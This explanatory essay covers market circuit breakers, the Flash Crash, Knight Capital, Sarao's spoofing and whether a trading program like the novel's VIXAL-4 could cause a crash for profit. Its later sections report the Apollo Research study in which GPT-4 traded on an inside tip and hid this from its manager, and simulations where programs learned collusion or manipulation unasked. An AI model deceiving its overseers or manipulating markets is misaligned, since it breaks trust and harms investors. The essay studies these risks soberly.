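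Until now the bands have applied only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., but several exchanges are preparing to trade shares 23 hours a day. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) adds overnight bands, which the exchanges expect to start on 6 December 2026. Between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. the lower limit will be 20% below the lower of the closing price and the 7:45 p.m. price, and the upper limit will be 20% above the higher of the two. If a share closes at $40 and slips to $38 by 7:45 p.m., it can trade overnight between $30.40 and $48. The limits stay fixed all night, and reaching one doesn't cause an automatic pause, although the share's main exchange may halt trading in it until the session ends. These protections are much looser than the daytime ones, even though there are fewer buyers overnight.

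### The market-wide thresholds

The exchanges also revised the market-wide circuit breakers, which had not tripped during the Flash Crash. The new rules took effect in 2013 and became permanent in 2022. They track declines in the S&P 500 instead of the Dow, which covers far fewer companies.

| Level | On 6 May 2010 (fall in the Dow) | Since 2013 (fall in the S&P 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%: one hour before 2 p.m., 30 minutes until 2:30, then no halt | 7%: 15 minutes, but no halt from 3:25 p.m. |
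| 2 | 20%: two hours before 1 p.m., one hour until 2, then the rest of the day | 13%: 15 minutes, but no halt from 3:25 p.m. |
| 3 | 30%: the rest of the day | 20%: the rest of the day |

At its worst on 6 May the S&P 500 was down more than 8%. The present rules would have stopped all US share trading at about 2:45 p.m., around the time of Chicago's five-second pause in the E-mini. It is less clear that this would have helped. The Dow regained 543 points in about a minute and a half, whereas a halt would have frozen the market near its low for 15 minutes. But a halt would also have spared people whose stop-loss orders sold in those minutes, and nobody could have known at 2:45 that prices were about to rebound.

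### How the rules have performed

The first big failure after 2010 began inside a single firm, Knight Capital, one of the largest US share traders. On 1 August 2012 Knight installed new software on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on an old function. The eighth server still had that function, so the signal switched it on again. The function was supposed to stop when a customer's order was complete, but years earlier Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, so the server kept sending orders indefinitely.

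In about 45 minutes, Knight's faulty trading system turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades. Staff trying to fix the fault removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to malfunction in the same way. Knight ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short, and lost more than $460 million.

Single-share pauses were little help. They didn't operate before 9:45 a.m., so Knight traded for 15 minutes without them, and most of the shares never moved 10% in five minutes. The relevant safeguard was the Market Access Rule, which Knight had not followed properly. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected it to a system that could block orders. The final positions were more than 3,000 times the limit. In 2013 Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under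 the rule.

Limit up-limit down faced its most severe test on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy sent US shares down sharply at the open. The system paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, most of them ETFs. An ETF's market makers need to know what its holdings are worth and to trade them as a hedge, which is difficult when some are paused or haven't opened. One large ETF that tracks the S&P 500 fell about 26%, while the index was never down much more than 5%. The bands kept each trade within set limits, but repeated pauses and reopenings allowed the ETF's price to fall in steps to far below the fund's value.

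At that time the bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) ended this doubling. Exchanges also changed how they reopen a share after a pause, so that they delay the auction longer when buyers and sellers are far apart.

The market-wide breakers first halted trading under the new thresholds in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. They did so on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, each time for 15 minutes after a 7% fall in the S&P 500. The index closed those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12% and 5.2%, and never reached the second threshold. It kept falling until the 23rd, but there was no market-wide repeat of the penny trades of 2010. The tariff sell-off of 7 April 2025 stayed well short of triggering a halt.

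Halts in individual shares are routine by comparison. The LULD Plan Operating Committee counted 10,763 pauses in 2025, or about 43 a day, 22.5% more than in 2024. Fewer than one a day involved the thousand or so largest companies. Shares entered 97,195 limit states, 11% of which became pauses. The other 89% ended within 15 seconds because somebody traded with or withdrew the order at the edge of the band, so these were mostly brief gaps in the order book. The committee, which is made up of the organisations that operate the bands, concluded that no adjustment was needed. Its figures can't show how prices would have moved without the bands.

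South Korea's market has had a much rougher 2026. On 6 November its main index, the KOSPI, dropped more than 8% within three minutes of opening, after technology shares had plunged in New York, and the exchange halted trading for 20 minutes. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counted it as the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year. Korea also has a measure called a sidecar, which holds back automated orders for a few minutes. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reported that the exchange used it at 9:34, eleven minutes after trading had resumed. The selling pressure had outlasted the first halt, which could not resolve investors' fear that the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would slow the building of AI data centres.

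### Do halts hurry sellers along?

Critics of circuit breakers argue that they can cause the falls they are meant to contain. If the market is down 6% and trading will stop at 7%, anyone who must sell today has a reason to sell before the halt. Their selling pushes the price to the threshold. This is called the "magnet effect" because the threshold seems to attract the price. In a 1994 model by the finance professor Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, traders bring their orders forward as a halt becomes more likely, which can make prices more volatile and the halt even more likely.

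In January 2016 China introduced circuit breakers that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. They tripped on the first day, 4 January, and again on the 7th, when trading resumed for only a minute or two after the first halt before the fall reached 7%. The authorities suspended the system that night, after four days. Something similar had happened in New York in October 1997, when the market reached the second threshold 24 minutes after trading resumed.

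Both markets might have kept falling without a threshold, since prices close to a limit have usually been falling for a reason. A better test is whether prices accelerate as they approach the limit. In 2003 David Cho and colleagues studied Taiwan, where each share had a fixed daily limit of 7% in either direction. They found clear acceleration towards the upper limit but only weak evidence of it towards the lower limit. This fits poorly with the usual form of the theory, which is about panic selling.

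March 2020 is evidence against a strong magnet effect in the United States, because none of the four halts led to a rush towards 13%. It is weaker evidence about the approach to 7%, because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, after bad news overnight, and sellers had hardly any time to see the threshold coming. The design probably matters a good deal. China's thresholds were two percentage points apart and the second ended trading for the day, whereas the first two American thresholds are six points apart and each stops trading for only 15 minutes. A limit up-limit down band moves with the price and leads to a short pause, which gives traders even less reason to hurry.

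### VIXAL-4 under the present rules

Price bands and halts would limit how far Procter & Gamble could drop in a few minutes, whether VIXAL-4 or anyone else was selling. They would not stop Hoffmann's fund from running a program that its own staff no longer understood, as Knight did with much simpler software.

The Market Access Rule comes closer to restraining a fund like the one in the novel. The broker that handles a Geneva hedge fund's US share orders must control the limits on them, so Quarry couldn't escape those limits by firing his own risk officer. The rule also requires a check for orders that look like mistakes, and one of the program's bets looked like a mistake even to Hoffmann. The check might have caught a single order to sell six million shares, but probably not thousands of small orders adding up to the same amount.

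The broker sets its limits to check that the client can pay, not that its strategy makes sense, and Hoffmann's fund can pay. If the fund spreads its trades among several brokers, each broker sees only the trades it handles. The investment firm Archegos spread its bets on rising shares across contracts with several banks, which lost more than $10 billion when it collapsed in March 2021.

Since 2018, European Union rules have required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have an off switch that can cancel all their open orders at once. A broker can also stop accepting a client's orders. This would be more effective against VIXAL-4 than burning down the warehouse, because the program could move to other computers but would still need someone to take its trades. However, somebody would have to ask the broker to stop, and Quarry had little reason to ask because he was delighted with the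 results. Cancelling orders also leaves existing positions in place. Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted shares after it had stopped its faulty program, and VIXAL-4 had made many of its bets before the partners saw them.

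## Whether a trading program could cause a crash to profit from it

In the novel, VIXAL-4 helps to bring on the crash that enriches its fund, without being told to. For this to happen in reality, a single trader would have to be able to move the whole market and profit from doing so, and a program would have to learn the method unasked. Each of these needs its own evidence, since a trader can easily move a market and lose money on it, as most people who sell in a panic do.

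### The warnings of 2011

The UK government was looking into the same possibility when Harris's book came out. Its Foresight project had asked academics to review computer trading, and three of their papers were published together as *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2011). In the first, Jean-Pierre Zigrand, Dave Cliff and Terrence Hendershott wrote that if traders could profit from deliberately pushing prices into a cascade, they would have an incentive to create instability. But they lacked the data to tell how common this was, "assuming it exists at all", and knew of no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had made prices more volatile.

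In another Foresight review, *Crashes and high frequency trading*, Sornette and von der Becke (2011) expected firms to develop "crash algorithms" that would trade during market stress to profit from it. Such a program could profit from a fall it had not started, although its selling might deepen the fall.

Cliff, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, was more concerned that people would not understand what their programs were doing. The working paper's technology chapter drew on *Technology trends in the financial markets*, a separate review he had written with Brown and Treleaven. The chapter predicted trading programs that learn from experience and are designed by other programs. Because humans would be so little involved, the programs' behaviour might be "extremely difficult to understand or explain". Cheap rented computing would also let people without a hedge fund's money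 use such methods.

A program that nobody understands could be pursuing a harmful strategy or a harmless one, and Cliff's warning is that people might not notice if it were harmful. The first Foresight paper pointed out that a market can be unstable even if every program in it is stable on its own, so testing each program separately would not be enough.

Tonkin quoted these papers in his feature on the novel. He attributed to the SEC the finding that HFT algorithms were "clearly a contributing factor" in the Flash Crash, but the words come from *Regulatory Issues Raised by the Impact of Technological Changes on Market Integrity* (2011), a consultation report by IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators. IOSCO was writing about algorithms in general, which would include the Sell Algorithm, as well as HFT. It did not suggest that anyone had wanted a crash.

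### Navinder Sarao's sell orders

In April 2015 US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao of pushing the market down for profit on 6 May 2010. Sarao, aged 36, traded E-minis from his parents' house in Hounslow, west London. He faced 22 criminal counts and a civil suit from the CFTC. According to Fortune (2015), US regulators had never before alleged that manipulation played a part in the crash. In their 2010 report, they blamed the mutual fund company's sale and did not mention Sarao.

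The charges concerned spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao had commercial trading software adapted to do this automatically. The program placed several large sell orders a few steps above the best offer and moved them with the market price, so that they stayed visible but buyers would not reach them. Other traders saw many contracts for sale and lowered their prices. Sarao could sell before this happened and buy back more cheaply, then switch the program off and let the price recover. The CFTC alleged that he often turned it on and off several times a day, used it on more than 400 days in five years, and made over $40 million from trading E-minis.

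According to the criminal complaint, reprinted in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, the program's main run on 6 May lasted from 11:17 a.m. to 1:40 p.m. Chicago time (12:17 to 2:40 p.m. in New York). During that time, Sarao's orders made up 20 to 29% of the E-minis on offer, and the price fell 3.61%. He also placed other large sell orders and cancelled 132 of them. His net profit for the day was about $879,018.

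Themis Trading, a brokerage firm, pointed out that, according to the complaint, Sarao modified orders for more than 20 million contracts that day, while the rest of the market modified fewer than 19 million. But his total counts the same contract again each time his program moved the order. His orders in the book at any moment were worth close to $200 million, or about 3,600 contracts, less than a twentieth of what the mutual fund company set out to sell.

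Sarao's profit of $879,018 was also small for someone connected with a trillion-dollar fall. At $50 per index point, a trader would make that much by selling about 430 contracts at the start of the 3.61% decline and buying them back at the end. Like VIXAL-4, though, Sarao profited from volatile markets. In a 2012 email he wrote that he had made most of his net worth on no more than 20 volatile trading days.

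Aitan Goelman, the CFTC's head of enforcement, called Sarao "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance between buy and sell orders, which he described as one of the conditions that led to the crash. The agency's expert witness was Hendershott, who with his co-authors had wondered in the Foresight paper whether such traders existed. FindKnowDo's commentary on the court papers, *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, quotes him as concluding that Sarao's program contributed to the imbalances before the crash. It rightly separates whether Sarao broke the law from whether his orders made any meaningful difference that day.

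In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, the economist Eric Aldrich, the law professor and former SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest, and the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin examined the whole E-mini order book millisecond by millisecond. The order book includes the orders a spoofer cancels, which records of completed trades leave out. The three thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash, and they doubted that he could have foreseen one. The data seemed to them to fit the regulators' original explanation, and in their simulation a large, badly handled sale in a nervous market produced a similar collapse.

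Sarao's main run of spoofing ended at 2:40, just before the four minutes in which the E-mini fell 3%, and he used the program on hundreds of other days without a crash. Both facts suggest that he didn't cause the crash, but they don't clear him entirely. A market that has lost its buyers stays fragile after the spoofing stops. The crash-free days don't settle the question either, because the mutual fund company had also made a sale of this size before without causing a crash. The simulation shows that a crash can happen without a spoofer, but not that Sarao had no effect.

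In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He also agreed to pay more than $38 million and accept a permanent trading ban, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case*. In the settlement with the CFTC he admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, but he did not admit causing the crash. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement. He had already spent four months in a British prison.

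### Making money from a fall

Suppose a trader sells *Q* contracts, starting at price *P*, and each sale lowers the price by a small amount *λ*. The trader receives an average of *P* − *λQ*/2 per contract. If each purchase raises the price by the same amount, buying the contracts back also costs an average of *P* − *λQ*/2 each, so the trader makes no profit, even before fees.

The trader makes money only if other people sell too. If their selling lowers the price by a further *D* before the trader buys back, the profit is *Q* × *D*. For example, if selling 10,000 E-minis lowers the price by 10 points and frightened investors then push it down another 20, the trader makes 10,000 × 20 × $50, or $10 million. If bargain hunters instead raise it by 5 points, the trader loses $2.5 million. Sarao's method was cheaper because the orders he hoped would frighten others into selling never had to be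 filled.

Another way is to push prices in one market and hold a larger bet in a related one. In July 2025 SEBI, India's securities regulator, accused the American trading firm Jane Street of doing this with an index of Indian bank shares. According to SEBI, on the morning of 17 January 2024 the firm bought bank shares and futures worth about 44 billion rupees, which held the index up. At the same time it took a far larger position in options that would gain if the index fell. Later that day it sold the shares and futures. It lost about 0.6 billion rupees on them and made about 7.3 billion on the options.

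Jane Street denied manipulating the market, described its trading as ordinary arbitrage and challenged the order. If SEBI is right, a firm that trades by algorithm moved a national index and made far more from the movement than it spent causing it. But a move of a percent or so is not a crash, and SEBI accused the firm of a deliberate scheme and did not suggest that its programs had originated it. VIXAL-4's positions are broadly similar to Jane Street's, since it holds its options and short sales before prices collapse.

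### What programs have learned in simulations

The finance economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether trading programs could learn to exploit a market together without being told to. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), they simulated a market with several self-learning programs, a market maker who set prices, and other investors, some of whom traded at random. Each program knew what the asset was really worth and chose how much to buy or sell. The programs couldn't communicate, and their only goal was profit.

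They use Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running score for every action in every situation. After each trade it updates the score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score available next)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and ρ sets how much future profit counts. The program tries many actions at random at first, then increasingly picks those with the highest scores.

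In an invented example, two programs trade an asset worth $12 more than its starting price, and every 1,000 shares bought raises the price by $1.

| Behaviour | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 each | $8 | $16,000 each |
| Both hold back | 3,000 each | $6 | $18,000 each |
| One holds back, the other doesn't | 3,000 and 4,500 | $7.50 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

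Both programs earn more if both hold back, but each could earn still more by buying more while the other holds back. Human traders might solve this by illegally agreeing to hold back. In the simulations, the programs often ended up holding back without an agreement, and earned more than they would have by competing.

Dou and colleagues found two ways this could happen. In the first, the programs learned to trade cautiously as long as the price behaved as expected, and to trade aggressively for a while after it moved too far, which punished any program that had traded more aggressively than the rest. This worked only if prices were not too efficient and there was little random trading, because otherwise the programs could not tell a rival's large order from noise. In the second, which required no such strategy, a program would try a large order, lose money through bad luck, give large orders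 a low score and stop trying them. Because all the programs learned by the same method, they all became too cautious and profited as a result.

This is good evidence that programs can learn a harmful strategy that nobody intended, at least in a simulated market. But it does little to show that they could cause a crash, because they profit by trading less, which makes prices move too little, and the model includes no panic for them to exploit.

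A 2020 experiment by the Japanese researcher Takanobu Mizuta comes closer to the novel. Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the most successful strategies and recombines them, to train a trading program in a simulated market. He did not program it to manipulate prices, but the algorithm selected manipulation as the most profitable strategy.

The artificial market was essential because its prices responded to the program's orders. A program trained on past prices can't learn manipulation this way, because its orders don't change the recorded prices. It would have to learn from live trading or from a simulation that responds to its orders. Even Mizuta's program only learned to move a price, which is a much smaller effect than a market crash.

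Programs built on language models may not need to learn by trial and error. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of a simulated share portfolio. They pressured it to perform and gave it an inside tip, after its manager had made clear that insider trading was forbidden. In most runs it traded on the tip and hid the reason from the manager, though nobody had trained it to do this. A language model's training text also includes a good deal about the Flash Crash and Sarao, so it would not have to discover spoofing by experiment.

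### What regulators expect

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) contains the clearest official version of Harris's plot. In it, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee imagines trading models more autonomous than today's, which might learn that they profit more in periods of stress and then "take actions actively to increase the likelihood of such events". The committee adds that collusion and other manipulation might emerge "without the human manager's intention or awareness".

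Both statements are about what might happen. The same paper noted that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely used, although firms already used older machine-learning methods to improve their predictions. The committee gave more space to a less dramatic danger, that many firms would rely on similar models or data, take similar positions and all sell at once. This would not require any program to have a crash as its goal, and it is much closer to what happened in 2010. The paper also said that AI could make markets safer by helping firms manage risk.

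In 2026 the Bank began to study such possibilities more systematically. Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for stress tests specific to AI. In a letter published on 16 April, the Bank told the committee that it was working through scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and on core financial markets, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. Later that year the Bank warned that AI was raising the risks to stability. The concerns reported in the news were cyberattacks and "more stretched" share prices, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026). The concern about share prices doesn't depend on AI trading, since investors could cause a crash by overpaying for AI companies.

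AI agents have already traded with real money. In October 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts without human help. After about two and a half weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up roughly 22%, OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost more than 60%, and four of the six had lost money. Those models are now well behind the best, and the results of one short contest mostly reflect luck. Their combined $60,000 was also too little to move the market.

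### The obstacles

Competition is probably the biggest obstacle. If a program pushes prices below what shares are worth and rivals recognise the pattern, they will buy, *D* in the formula above will become negative, and the program will lose money. If rivals join the selling instead, *D* grows. In their Foresight paper on liquidity, Oliver Linton and Maureen O'Hara expected programs that prey on other programs to appear, but thought that growing competition should limit the damage. Sornette and von der Becke were less hopeful, because programs that adapt to the same market tend to crowd into the same trades.

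Crashes are also too rare for a program to learn from by trial and error. Q-learning needs an enormous number of repetitions, which a simulation can supply and a real market can't. A fund that tried to cause a crash and failed might not survive to try again. These are strong reasons to doubt that a program like Mizuta's would discover the strategy in live trading, but weaker reasons to doubt that a language model would, because it can reason from written accounts.

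Exchanges limit how many futures contracts one trader may hold, which restricts *Q*. But they grant exemptions for hedging, and a limit on E-minis does not apply to short sales of shares or bets placed in other countries. Price bands and trading halts restrict *D*, at least for a few minutes at a time.

Surveillance is harder to rely on. Every order on the Chicago exchange carried a code identifying the trader, but the authorities took five years to charge Sarao. Themis Trading complained that they could have used the code to find his orders at once. In 2011 IOSCO was already asking whether the old rules on manipulation still suited computer trading, since ordinary HFT firms also place orders at many prices and cancel most of them. Spoofers differ from these firms in their intent. US law has banned spoofing by name since July 2011 and defines it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel.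 Prosecutors could read Sarao's emails to learn what he intended, but a program that has taught itself to spoof may leave no such evidence.

The case that a trading program might seek a crash still rests on simulations and official scenarios. None of the experiments or warnings described here involves a real crash that a learning program set out to cause. If one occurred, the trading records would show what the program had sold and when, but not why. A program trained only to make money might contain no instruction about crashes for an investigator to find.
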